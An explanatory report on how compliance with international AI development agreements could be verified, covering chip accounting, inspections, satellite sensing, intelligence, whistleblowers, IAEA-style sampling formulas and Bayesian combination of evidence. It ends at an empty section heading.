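# Detection probability and deterrence in the verification of AI agreements

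## What an AI agreement would limit and where evidence of cheating would come from

An international agreement on AI development would oblige governments to keep AI work on their territory, including work by private companies, within agreed limits. Verification means checking that the other governments do so. A state that holds back while a rival secretly carries on may lose ground and still face the danger that led it to sign. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, suggests that states might cooperate only if they can check on each other.

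Evidence of cheating would come from the other side's own reports, inspectors' visits, satellite images, spying and tips from insiders. Any of these can miss a violation or raise suspicion where there is none, so a verifier would have only some probability of catching a cheater. A government tempted to cheat has to weigh that probability against what it hopes to gain.

### Why the proposals centre on chips

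Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised AI chips, usually for several months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, ASML alone builds the lithography machines that this requires, and two or three firms dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues grant that China has a growing supply chain of its own, but they still think inspectors could watch production.

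Instead of limiting AI chips, an agreement could in principle ban dangerous abilities. This would address the danger more directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. AI also requires electricity and algorithms, but Baker and colleagues set them aside because they have much broader uses than AI chips.

Computation is therefore a proxy for ability, and it becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a cluster one twenty-seventh the size could reach the same level after three years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. This is why their proposal restricts research into better training methods as well as the chips.

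Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The proposals measure computing power, the rate at which chips perform these steps, in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A verifier can use this unit to add up the computing power of chips of different makes.

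### What the MIRI draft would limit

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a paper containing a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of models that already exist when it takes effect to 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP but within these limits would need advance approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither.

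These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose that figure partly to allow for better algorithms, and they call their numbers best guesses.

The draft also requires any cluster larger than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. This threshold follows from the training ceilings. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule quite easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

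Each state would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of them, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the coalition's technical body had certified their destruction. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. The draft sets out enforcement steps that start with diplomacy and sanctions.

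Other agreements could require much less. Baker and colleagues consider rules such as compulsory risk tests before a developer releases a model widely, and they look only at activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. To enforce a rule at that scale, a verifier would look for industrial-scale facilities, while MIRI's 16-chip threshold also covers equipment that would fit in a few server cabinets. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that threshold to be challenging to enforce.

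### Three ways to cheat

A state could misuse a declared site. The chips would be at their registered location, but the operator would run a forbidden training job or leave part of the work out of its reports.

A party to the agreement could hide a data center by leaving it out of its declarations. The data center would need chips, so at some point those chips must also have gone missing from the records.

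A country could also hide chips before the agreement starts by leaving part of its existing stock off the opening register. All later bookkeeping starts from that register, so if it is wrong, every later update can balance and still be wrong. Scher and colleagues insist on locating the existing stock for this reason, and expect China and the United States each to assume the other is hiding chips. Their appendix on finding chips also covers how many a search would miss.

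These three ways correspond roughly to the checks that Baker and colleagues think a verifier must complete: that declared work follows the rules, that it accounts for everything known data centers do, and that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. They add that a cheater trying to avoid detection will target the weakest check, unless the cheater spreads small violations over several checks at once. Excellent monitoring of declared sites therefore helps little if hidden ones are easy to run.

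### Five channels of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, and they think each could verify compliance alone if fully built. The earlier *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, grouped by whose cooperation they require. Both lists can be sorted into five channels, or sources of evidence about compliance.

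| Channel | Layers in Baker and colleagues | Methods in Wasil and colleagues | Cheating it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, with chip accounting | On-chip security features; network taps; analog sensors | Chip location tracking; chip-based reporting | Misused sites; hidden chips, if other records show them |
| Inspections | Interviews of personnel | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | Misused sites; hidden sites, once someone has located them |
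| Remote sensing | None (satellite images are a supplement) | Remote sensing | Hidden sites |
| Intelligence | National intelligence activities | Energy monitoring; customs data; financial intelligence | All three |
| Whistleblowers | Whistleblower programs | Whistleblowers | All three |

A state would declare its chips and how it uses them, and chip accounting would check whether those declarations add up. At a declared site, for instance, inspectors could use power meters to estimate the total computation, while trusted machines re-ran a sample of the declared work. A large gap between the total and the declared work would point to misuse. Production and sales records could also expose chips missing from the register. The main weakness is that the state being checked supplies much of the data, and the technology that would make the data trustworthy is unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect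 that determined states will be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip devices until research has advanced substantially. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate, say that on-chip mechanisms fit for use against a capable state are two to five years away.

Inspectors can count chips, check seals and cameras, and question staff. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it began. Inspection therefore works well against misuse of a declared site, but inspectors need outside information to find a hidden one. Even a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request, depends on someone else's lead. Access is the weak point, because governments may resist visits as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The MIRI draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access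 at the most sensitive facilities, which would presumably include military ones.

Remote sensing looks for data centers from above, by their buildings and their heat, and requires no permission. Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images particularly promising because the heat of so many chips is hard to mask, but Baker and colleagues rank satellite images among the less robust supplements. An image can reveal a large building that consumes a lot of power, but it cannot show what the computers inside are doing or reveal chips in storage. Scher and colleagues judge that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be difficult to find. These estimates are informed judgments and are not based on measured detection rates.

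Intelligence covers what a state learns secretly from agents, intercepted messages and hacked networks, as well as patterns in trade, finance and power supply. One such pattern would be a sudden rise in chip imports beyond what a region's declared sites could use. Intelligence can in principle catch all three ways of cheating, and a state can start using it without anyone's consent. However, its evidence is hard to share, so a government might be sure of a violation and still fail to convince the other parties. Baker and colleagues list as drawbacks that third parties can hardly verify it and that nobody knows how effective it would be.

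Whistleblowers are insiders who report a violation. They know what the work is for, which satellites cannot detect, and a program to protect and reward them needs no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million. It is less clear how well such rewards would work in a state project, where the employer also controls the police. According to Baker and colleagues, whether anyone reports a violation depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

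### Where negotiations stood in late 2026

No treaty of this kind exists, and diplomacy in 2026 produced talks about AI risks but no limits on AI development. The talks between Washington and Beijing grew out of a summit in May, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which lists verification among the concerns that make them vulnerable. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments set up a regular dialogue in September, due to meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions a ceiling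 on training or any means of checking one. The incident channel was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement he described covers the use of AI in war but not its development, and it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety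 risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Chips, which an agreement would have to count, remain in dispute. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The United States and nine partners had also promised to work together against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Their cooperation might eventually produce records useful for chip accounting, but China is not part of it.

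Interest in verification has come mostly from outside government. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries might check each other's commitments. They conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing before anyone could settle on a workable arrangement.

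### An invented case

No AI agreement exists, and therefore no record of violations, so the following example is hypothetical. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of what any state has done or could do.

Suppose a state joins an agreement like the MIRI draft but keeps 200,000 H100e off its register and runs them as a hidden cluster for two years. The chips alone would cost about $6 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. On their assumptions about efficiency, the cluster would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about an hour and a half and could do 12,500 times that amount in two years.

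The state's declared sites may comply fully, in which case monitoring them would reveal nothing. Chip accounting could reveal a gap of 200,000 H100e, but only if someone else's records show the chips. Satellites could spot the cluster, whether it occupies one very large site or several smaller ones. Intelligence services can look for the purchases and the power supply, and the people who build and run the cluster could disclose it. Inspectors need a location from one of these sources before they can visit.

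## What a detection probability measures

A detection probability is the chance that a given violation raises an alarm within a stated time. The alarm is the point at which the verifier acts, for example by demanding an explanation or asking for an inspection. A detection probability is only useful if it is given for a violation of a particular size and duration, with an assumption about how well the cheater hides it, because a change in any of these can turn a high probability into a low one.

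By Scher and colleagues' estimates, for instance, the same regime could be very likely to detect a site above 100,000 H100e and very unlikely to detect one below 100. Duration also matters, because every extra month gives satellites more passes and employees more chances to talk. If the state in the invented case ran its cluster for one month instead of two years, a cluster of the same size would be much harder to detect.

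How well the cheater hides is harder to quantify because it depends on both sides. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models nuclear detection as a race between a state's ability to evade and the world's ability to detect. Evasion starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50, in line with the common view that detectors are currently well ahead. These scores are abstract and can't be converted into probabilities. Evasion improves smoothly, while detection improves in jumps, which in the past have followed crises. If this is right, a detection probability can go out of date even when the treaty and the inspectors stay the same.

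A detection probability is also conditional on the violation having happened. Suppose a regime has a 90 percent chance of catching a certain violation and no alarm has gone off. The probability that the state is honest depends partly on how likely it was to cheat in the first place, so it need not be 90 percent.

### Suspicion, private confidence and proof

An alarm may require very little evidence or a great deal, so anyone who quotes a detection probability should say what counts as detection. There are roughly three stages:

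- **Suspicion:** something does not add up.
- **Private confidence:** the verifier's own analysts believe that a violation has taken place.
- **Proof:** the evidence would convince third parties, such as the other members of the agreement who would have to join in any sanctions.

In the invented case, import records showing more chips than the declared sites could hold would justify suspicion. An agent's report on the cluster might make one government confident, but that government might be unable to share the report without exposing the agent. Inspectors who entered the building and counted the chips would have proof.

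A verifier can suspect most violations but prove few of them. Suppose it relies almost entirely on satellites and spies. It comes to suspect 90 percent of violations of a certain size, becomes privately confident in half of those cases, and obtains proof in one in five of the confident cases. In this made-up example, the detection probability is 90 percent if detection means suspicion and 9 percent if it means proof.

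Nuclear inspectors have a routine for moving from suspicion towards proof. Under a system known as safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* calls an inconsistency in the records a discrepancy, which may have an innocent explanation. If the discrepancy involves roughly enough material for a bomb, the agency treats it as a possible anomaly, meaning a condition that might result from diversion. It also lists denying inspectors access as a possible anomaly.

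Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly define failure to cooperate as a violation in itself. A verifier who could not prove that a cluster existed might still prove that the state had turned inspectors away. This only helps if the verifier has a right to ask for the visit. In the nuclear system, national intelligence agencies voluntarily pass tips to the IAEA, which can then investigate a suspect site. Such investigations are much more frequent in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lowers the political bar for them (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

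### How the IAEA set its goals

The IAEA had to turn the aim of catching a state that is making a bomb into something inspectors could plan for, so it specified an amount, a time and a probability.

The amount is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material that the agency judges could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. The time is based on an estimate of how long a state would need to convert the material into metal weapon parts, assuming it has already built the necessary plants and tested the processes. Material closer to weapon form therefore needs more frequent checks.

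| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal; 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

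The timeliness goals applied to states for which the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity. A verifier who met them could still be too late, because a state that took plutonium metal might finish converting it well within the month.

In 2001 the IAEA used 90 percent as its high level of detection probability and 20 percent as its low level. The 2022 edition of its glossary adds a medium level of 50 percent. It also describes targets for individual states, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. Such a target specifies the size of the violation and the time allowed, but leaves the cheater's skill to the agency's analysis of how a state might cheat.

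An AI agreement could copy this structure, but the numbers would be harder to choose. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Violations could also happen too quickly for any inspection schedule. In the invented case, the hidden cluster passes the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about an hour and a half. The verifier would have to base its deadline on the time needed for some larger amount of forbidden computation, and how long that would be is a separate question.

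### Random sampling at a declared site

Some detection probabilities follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a declared data center has N racks (cabinets of servers), its operator misuses r of them, and inspectors check n racks at random. Each check has a 1 − r/N chance of missing the misused racks, so the chance that all n checks miss them is about (1 − r/N)ⁿ.

If 20 of 1,000 racks are misused, each check has a 98 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 50 checks all miss is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so inspectors have about a 64 percent chance of catching the operator after checking only 5 percent of the racks. The formula allows for picking the same rack twice, which inspectors would not do, so the exact chance of catching the operator is higher, but by less than one percentage point.

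To plan an inspection, a verifier needs the reverse calculation, from the desired probability to the number of checks. If inspectors check n of the N racks, any one misused rack escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all r escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b, the chance of missing that the verifier is willing to accept, and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

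The IAEA uses this formula to set its sample sizes. It finds r by dividing the amount of material it is worried about by the average amount in each item, so the sample size depends on the size of the violation it assumes. If 20 of 1,000 racks are misused and the acceptable chance of missing all of them is 10 percent, the formula gives 109 checks. The table applies the formula to other cases, using the agency's three levels of detection probability.

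| Misused racks out of 1,000 | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| 5 | 44 | 130 | 370 |
| 20 | 12 | 35 | 109 |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

The number of checks a verifier needs depends mostly on the share of racks misused, and smaller shares require more checks. If an operator misuses 2 percent of 100,000 racks, 116 checks are enough for a 90 percent chance of detection, hardly more than at the smaller site. If it misuses only 20 of the 100,000, the verifier needs 10,875 checks for the same chance.

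The arithmetic so far assumes that an inspector who checks a misused rack always recognises it. The IAEA distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it, and its detection probability combines the two. If each check recognises a misused rack only half the time, 109 checks give about 67 percent detection instead of 90, and the verifier needs about 218 checks to reach 90 percent.

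More checks raise the detection probability only if the test's failures are random. If there is a 50 percent chance that the operator has found a way to fool the test every time, 109 checks give a detection probability of 45 percent, and checking all 1,000 racks still gives only 50 percent. The IAEA similarly distinguishes random measurement errors, which repetition reduces, from systematic ones, which it does not. A high figure based on sampling alone is therefore an upper limit, and how far the real probability falls below it depends on how well the test withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

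Evidence can also disappear before anyone looks for it. A rack that ran a forbidden job in March may be running a permitted one in April. If the traces last a week and inspectors come once a month at a random moment, a visit has only about a one in four chance of happening while the traces remain.

### Sampling AI chips and re-running their work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to make the evidence last. Each AI chip would save a trace of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would read the traces from a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to show which training run had produced each one. In principle, a single trace from a forbidden run would prove the violation, even if the verifier had suspected nothing.

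Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to sample for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 chips, they would need about 24,300 samples a year to catch a run the size of the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 60 samples a year to catch a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier would catch some runs only after the developer had finished the model. Shavit notes that the verifier could act earlier by looking for runs at a fraction of the limit, but this would require more samples.

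Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor chips worldwide. To catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. However, the 10²⁴ ceiling in the MIRI draft would require about ten times as many by the same calculation. The estimate also assumes that the chips have secure logging. Shavit concedes that a verifier would have to exempt some chips until it could reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, and the estimate leaves those chips out.

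A verifier can sample computations as well as chips. The operator declares each job, with its code, data and results, and the verifier reruns a random selection of jobs on machines it trusts. For training, Baker and colleagues propose redoing the work between two neighbouring checkpoints, or saved copies of a partly trained model. For inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, the verifier would recompute the answers to a random sample of prompts.

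Suppose the trusted machines have 1 percent of the data center's computing power and need ten times as much computation as the original chips to repeat a job. They can then re-run one job in 1,000. An operator who falsifies 1,000 jobs has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and one who falsifies 2,300 has a 10 percent chance. Adding millions of honest jobs would not help the operator, because the verifier would still re-run one job in 1,000.

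Whether 1,000 false jobs matter depends on how large a job can be. If each one is a short answer from a chatbot, the cheater gains very little. But if a single job can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, one false job might be the entire forbidden training run, and the verifier would have a 0.1 percent chance of picking it. The rules would therefore have to cap job size or split large jobs into pieces that are sampled separately.

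Re-running also requires honest work to give the same result twice, and AI systems often don't. They may choose words at random, for example, or add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. A verifier who has to tolerate such differences may accept false results as honest ones. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition of inference and think each has a fairly simple remedy, such as recording the random choices or using whole-number arithmetic. Hardware faults would remain, but they are rare enough for the verifier to repeat any computation that shows a large mismatch.

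Training is harder to check than inference. A matching result shows that the declared program can produce the declared output, but the operator might have prepared a false record that passes the test. Some forgeries would leave errors in only a few places, so a random sample would probably miss them, just as 109 checks have an 11 percent chance of finding one bad rack in 1,000. For these cases, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment of the record. They also say that experiments on such defences have been limited and that it is unclear which combination would be enough. Until that is settled, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a re-run would detect a carefully forged job.

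### Why sampling says nothing about undeclared sites

Sampling can only find violations among the items on the list. In the invented case, every rack at the state's declared sites may comply with the agreement. Then r is zero, and the chance of missing the violation is (1 − 0)ⁿ, which equals one for any number of checks. A verifier could truthfully report a 90 percent detection probability at declared sites and still have no chance of catching a violation elsewhere by this method.

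The nuclear system had this weakness for decades. Its inspectors concentrated on declared material, and Allison and Herzog write that safeguards had largely missed Iraq's secret weapons program, which was discovered in 1991. In 1993 the IAEA began work on verifying that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

Baker found that safeguards built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although each of the weapons programs involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. He knows of no major failure by the stronger system that replaced those safeguards. This is encouraging, but he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and any program that nobody discovered would be missing from the record. The record therefore does not provide a detection probability for hidden sites.

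Sampling can help detect hidden chips if the list comes from someone other than the inspected state. A verifier with the manufacturers' production and sales records could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. This list would include the hidden chips, so the formulas would apply again. The state would be unable to present some of the chips, but the verifier would not learn from this where they were or whether anyone was using them.

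## Combining evidence from several channels

Combining evidence from chip registers, satellites, agents and informants can mean two different calculations. Treaty designers, and any government thinking of cheating, want to know in advance how likely it is that at least one channel will raise an alarm if a state cheats. An analyst who already has reports wants to know how likely it is that the state is cheating. These probabilities can differ widely, so a 59 percent chance of catching a cheater does not mean that an alarm is 59 percent likely to be genuine.

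### The chance that at least one channel raises an alarm

A hidden project stays hidden only if every channel misses it. Suppose channel i has a probability pᵢ of raising an alarm within a year while the violation is going on, so its chance of missing is 1 − pᵢ. If the channels are independent, meaning that one channel's success or failure doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance that all of them miss is the product of the separate misses. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

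1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table assumes a yearly chance of detection for each channel in the invented case of the hidden 200,000 H100e. These numbers are illustrative, not published estimates.

| Channel | Chance of an alarm in a year | Combined chance without this channel |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | 20% | 48% |
| Inspections | 10% | 54% |
| Remote sensing | 15% | 51% |
| Intelligence | 25% | 45% |
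| Whistleblowers | 10% | 54% |
| All five | 59% | |

The chance that all five channels miss is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 41 percent, so the chance that at least one detects the violation is 59 percent, as shown in the last row. If the chances in the second year are the same and independent of the first, the state escapes detection in both years with a probability of about 17 percent, and the detection probability over two years is 83 percent. The two-year figure is probably too high, because a state that escaped detection for a year is likely to be good at concealment.

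The 10 percent for inspections covers only what inspectors might pick up without a lead, for instance when staff at a declared site mention colleagues who have moved elsewhere.

The last column shows that each channel adds less than its own percentage. Intelligence has a 25 percent chance of catching the project but raises the total by only 14 points, because in many of the cases where it succeeds, another channel would have too. Reaching 90 percent within a year would take five independent channels with about a 37 percent chance each. Reaching it within two years would take about 21 percent per year from each.

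Adding up the five percentages would give 80 percent for one year and an impossible 160 percent for two. Newton (2024), in *Hints and Evidence*, criticises a similar approach to evaluating arms control exercises, which sums the strengths and weaknesses of the individual components. Such sums leave out how the components affect one another. Edmunds and Strait, in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Verification Regimes*, had earlier proposed assessing a regime as a whole, together with all the ways of evading it. They use a network or a fault tree, a diagram that traces an overall failure (here, an undetected violation) back to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it.

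The case for using several imperfect channels is still strong. Wasil and colleagues compare the channels to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* reaches the same conclusion by arguing that a cheater who has to stay secret fails if a single mechanism exposes them once.

### Redundant layers and the weakest check

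The formula assumes that every channel checks for the same violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater who can choose among several violations will choose the one with the weakest check. Each of their six layers contains one mechanism for every check, so a verifier with three full layers has three chances to catch any given violation.

The formula above therefore applies only to independent mechanisms for the same check. By Baker and colleagues' reasoning, the detection probability of a regime with several different checks is approximately that of its weakest check.

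Suppose a verifier has two independent mechanisms that each catch misuse of declared sites half the time, and two that each catch a hidden cluster 20 percent of the time. Together, they have a 75 percent chance of catching misuse and a 36 percent chance of catching a hidden cluster. A third such mechanism at the declared sites would raise the 75 percent to 88 percent, but a rational cheater would hide a cluster and still face a 36 percent chance of being caught. The same money would be better spent searching for hidden clusters.

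Baker and colleagues qualify this rule. A cheater may misuse a declared cluster despite the greater risk of detection, because hiding a cluster would cost much more. The chance of catching a mixture of small violations might also be higher or lower than the rule implies. They suggest guarding against mixtures with a buffer, such as setting each check's limit at half the amount that would count as a large-scale violation overall.

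A verifier's confidence that a state complies also falls as the number of claims it has to check grows. Baker and colleagues' full list has four claims, because it separates whether declared work took place as reported from whether it had the required properties. All four must be true if the state is compliant. They mention 90 percent as a level of confidence that a verifier might consider sufficient. If the verifier is 90 percent sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it should be only about 66 percent sure of all four.

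One proposal for verifying AI agreements relies on six "largely independent" layers. If the layers were fully independent and each caught a given violation half the time, together they would catch it more than 98 percent of the time. However, the technical layers are unfinished and the effectiveness of the others is unclear, so it would be premature to assign a real detection probability to any of the six.

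### Updating a suspicion with Bayes' rule

An analyst compares two explanations of the evidence, a violation and something innocent. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors one over the other. If satellites would detect a certain heat pattern in 60 percent of states hiding a cluster and in 20 percent of honest states, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favor of a violation.

Bayes' rule is simplest to use with odds. A probability of 1 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

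odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the pieces of evidence are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. Suppose an analyst initially puts the probability that a state has a hidden cluster at 1 percent (the prior probability). The analyst then receives four findings, whose ratios are again invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a violation | Probability |
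|---|---|---|---|
| Prior suspicion | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Unexplained heat | 3 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Unexplained power draw | 4 | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| Chips missing from the records | 5 | 60 to 99 | 38% |
| An insider's report | 10 | 600 to 99 | 86% |

The order of the findings does not affect the final probability, but it strongly affects which finding looks decisive. The insider's report looks decisive here because it raises the probability from 38 to 86 percent. If it had come first, it would have raised the probability only from 1 to 9 percent.

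The conclusion depends on the prior as well as the evidence. The same four findings raise the probability of a violation to 97 percent if the prior is 5 percent, but only to 38 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Two governments could therefore agree on every likelihood ratio and still disagree about whether to act, because one already distrusted the rival and the other didn't.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill 1991) uses a simple model to argue that a verification system can return more ambiguous evidence and still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. American officials had once wanted arms control systems that would give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. Bayes' rule shows one way a better system can give more ambiguous evidence. If good verification deters most cheating, the prior probability of a violation falls, perhaps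 from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Findings that would have made an analyst 86 percent sure of a violation under the weaker regime then justify only 38 percent confidence.

### What a year without alarms is worth

A year without alarms is also evidence, because honest states have such years more often than cheaters do. How much more often depends on the false alarm rate. If each of the five channels has a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a year, an honest state has a 0.98⁵, or 90 percent, chance of a year without alarms. The cheating state in the invented case has a 41 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.41 divided by 0.90, or about 0.46.

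An analyst who began with a 5 percent suspicion (odds of 1 to 19) should lower it to about 2.35 percent after a year without detections and to 1.1 percent after a second. The reduction comes entirely from channels that could have found the cluster, so a year of clean samples from declared sites alone would leave the suspicion at 5 percent.

The same numbers give a likelihood ratio for an alarm, which is the channel's detection probability divided by its false-alarm probability.

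| Channel | Ratio if it raises an alarm | Ratio if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | 10 | 0.82 |
| Inspections | 5 | 0.92 |
| Remote sensing | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| Intelligence | 12.5 | 0.77 |
| Whistleblowers | 5 | 0.92 |

These are averages over all the alarms a channel might raise. A particular report can count for more or less. The insider's report above counted for 10 because a detailed account is harder to explain away than a vague tip.

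Suppose intelligence raises an alarm and the other four channels don't. An analyst who looked only at the alarm would raise the estimated probability of a violation from 1 percent to 11 percent. One who also counted the lack of alarms from the other four would raise it only to 7 percent. The lack of alarms is easy to overlook because nobody files a report when, for example, no whistleblower comes forward.

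### Bayesian networks

Multiplying likelihood ratios goes wrong when two findings have the same innocent explanation. A smelter that nobody listed would give off heat and draw power, so someone who has already allowed for the heat should be less impressed by the power. A Bayesian network is a way of recording such connections. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something that may or may not be true, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly influences. Building and using one takes four steps:

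1. List the possible violation, the possible observations and whatever lies between them.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one of these directly affects the probability of another.
3. Give each node a table of probabilities for every state of the nodes that point to it.
4. Enter what has been observed, and let software use Bayes' rule to work out the probabilities of everything else.

The network needs a node between the hidden cluster and the heat and power readings, representing whether the state has a large building that uses a lot of power and that no declaration explains. Assume that a hidden cluster always requires such a building and that 20 percent of honest states have one too. If the building exists, satellites detect its heat 60 percent of the time and grid data show its power draw 80 percent of the time. If it doesn't, other causes produce a similar heat reading 10 percent of the time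 and a similar power reading 5 percent of the time.

The two findings still have individual likelihood ratios of 3 and 4. But they appear together in 48 percent of cheating states and 10 percent of honest ones, so their combined ratio is 4.8, not the 12 that multiplying them would give. With the missing chips and the insider's report unchanged, the final probability of cheating is 71 percent instead of 86.

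In *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity*, Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used a network of this kind to estimate how inclined a state was to seek nuclear weapons. The network combined the state's motivation, which depends on matters such as regional stability and perceived threats, with its nuclear capability. Experts at the laboratory supplied the probabilities. The researchers tested the network by "back-casting", which meant giving it data from a past year and comparing its prediction with what the state was known to be doing, on a scale from no interest to acquiring weapons. The data covered more than 150 countries between 1939 and 2000.

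Coles and colleagues found that social and technical factors together predicted better than either kind alone, although they concede that their models are not perfectly calibrated. These predictions describe a state's inclinations and are not evidence of a violation. They could supply the prior in Bayes' rule, which is otherwise the number most open to prejudice.

Other models from the same laboratory come closer to detection. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* describes networks that combine engineering knowledge, indicators for whole states and features of individual facilities. The team tested whether one of its models helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of proliferation experts. The test is useful for a tool meant to spread scarce expertise, but if the experts shared a mistake, the non-experts would learn it too.

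### Dempster–Shafer theory

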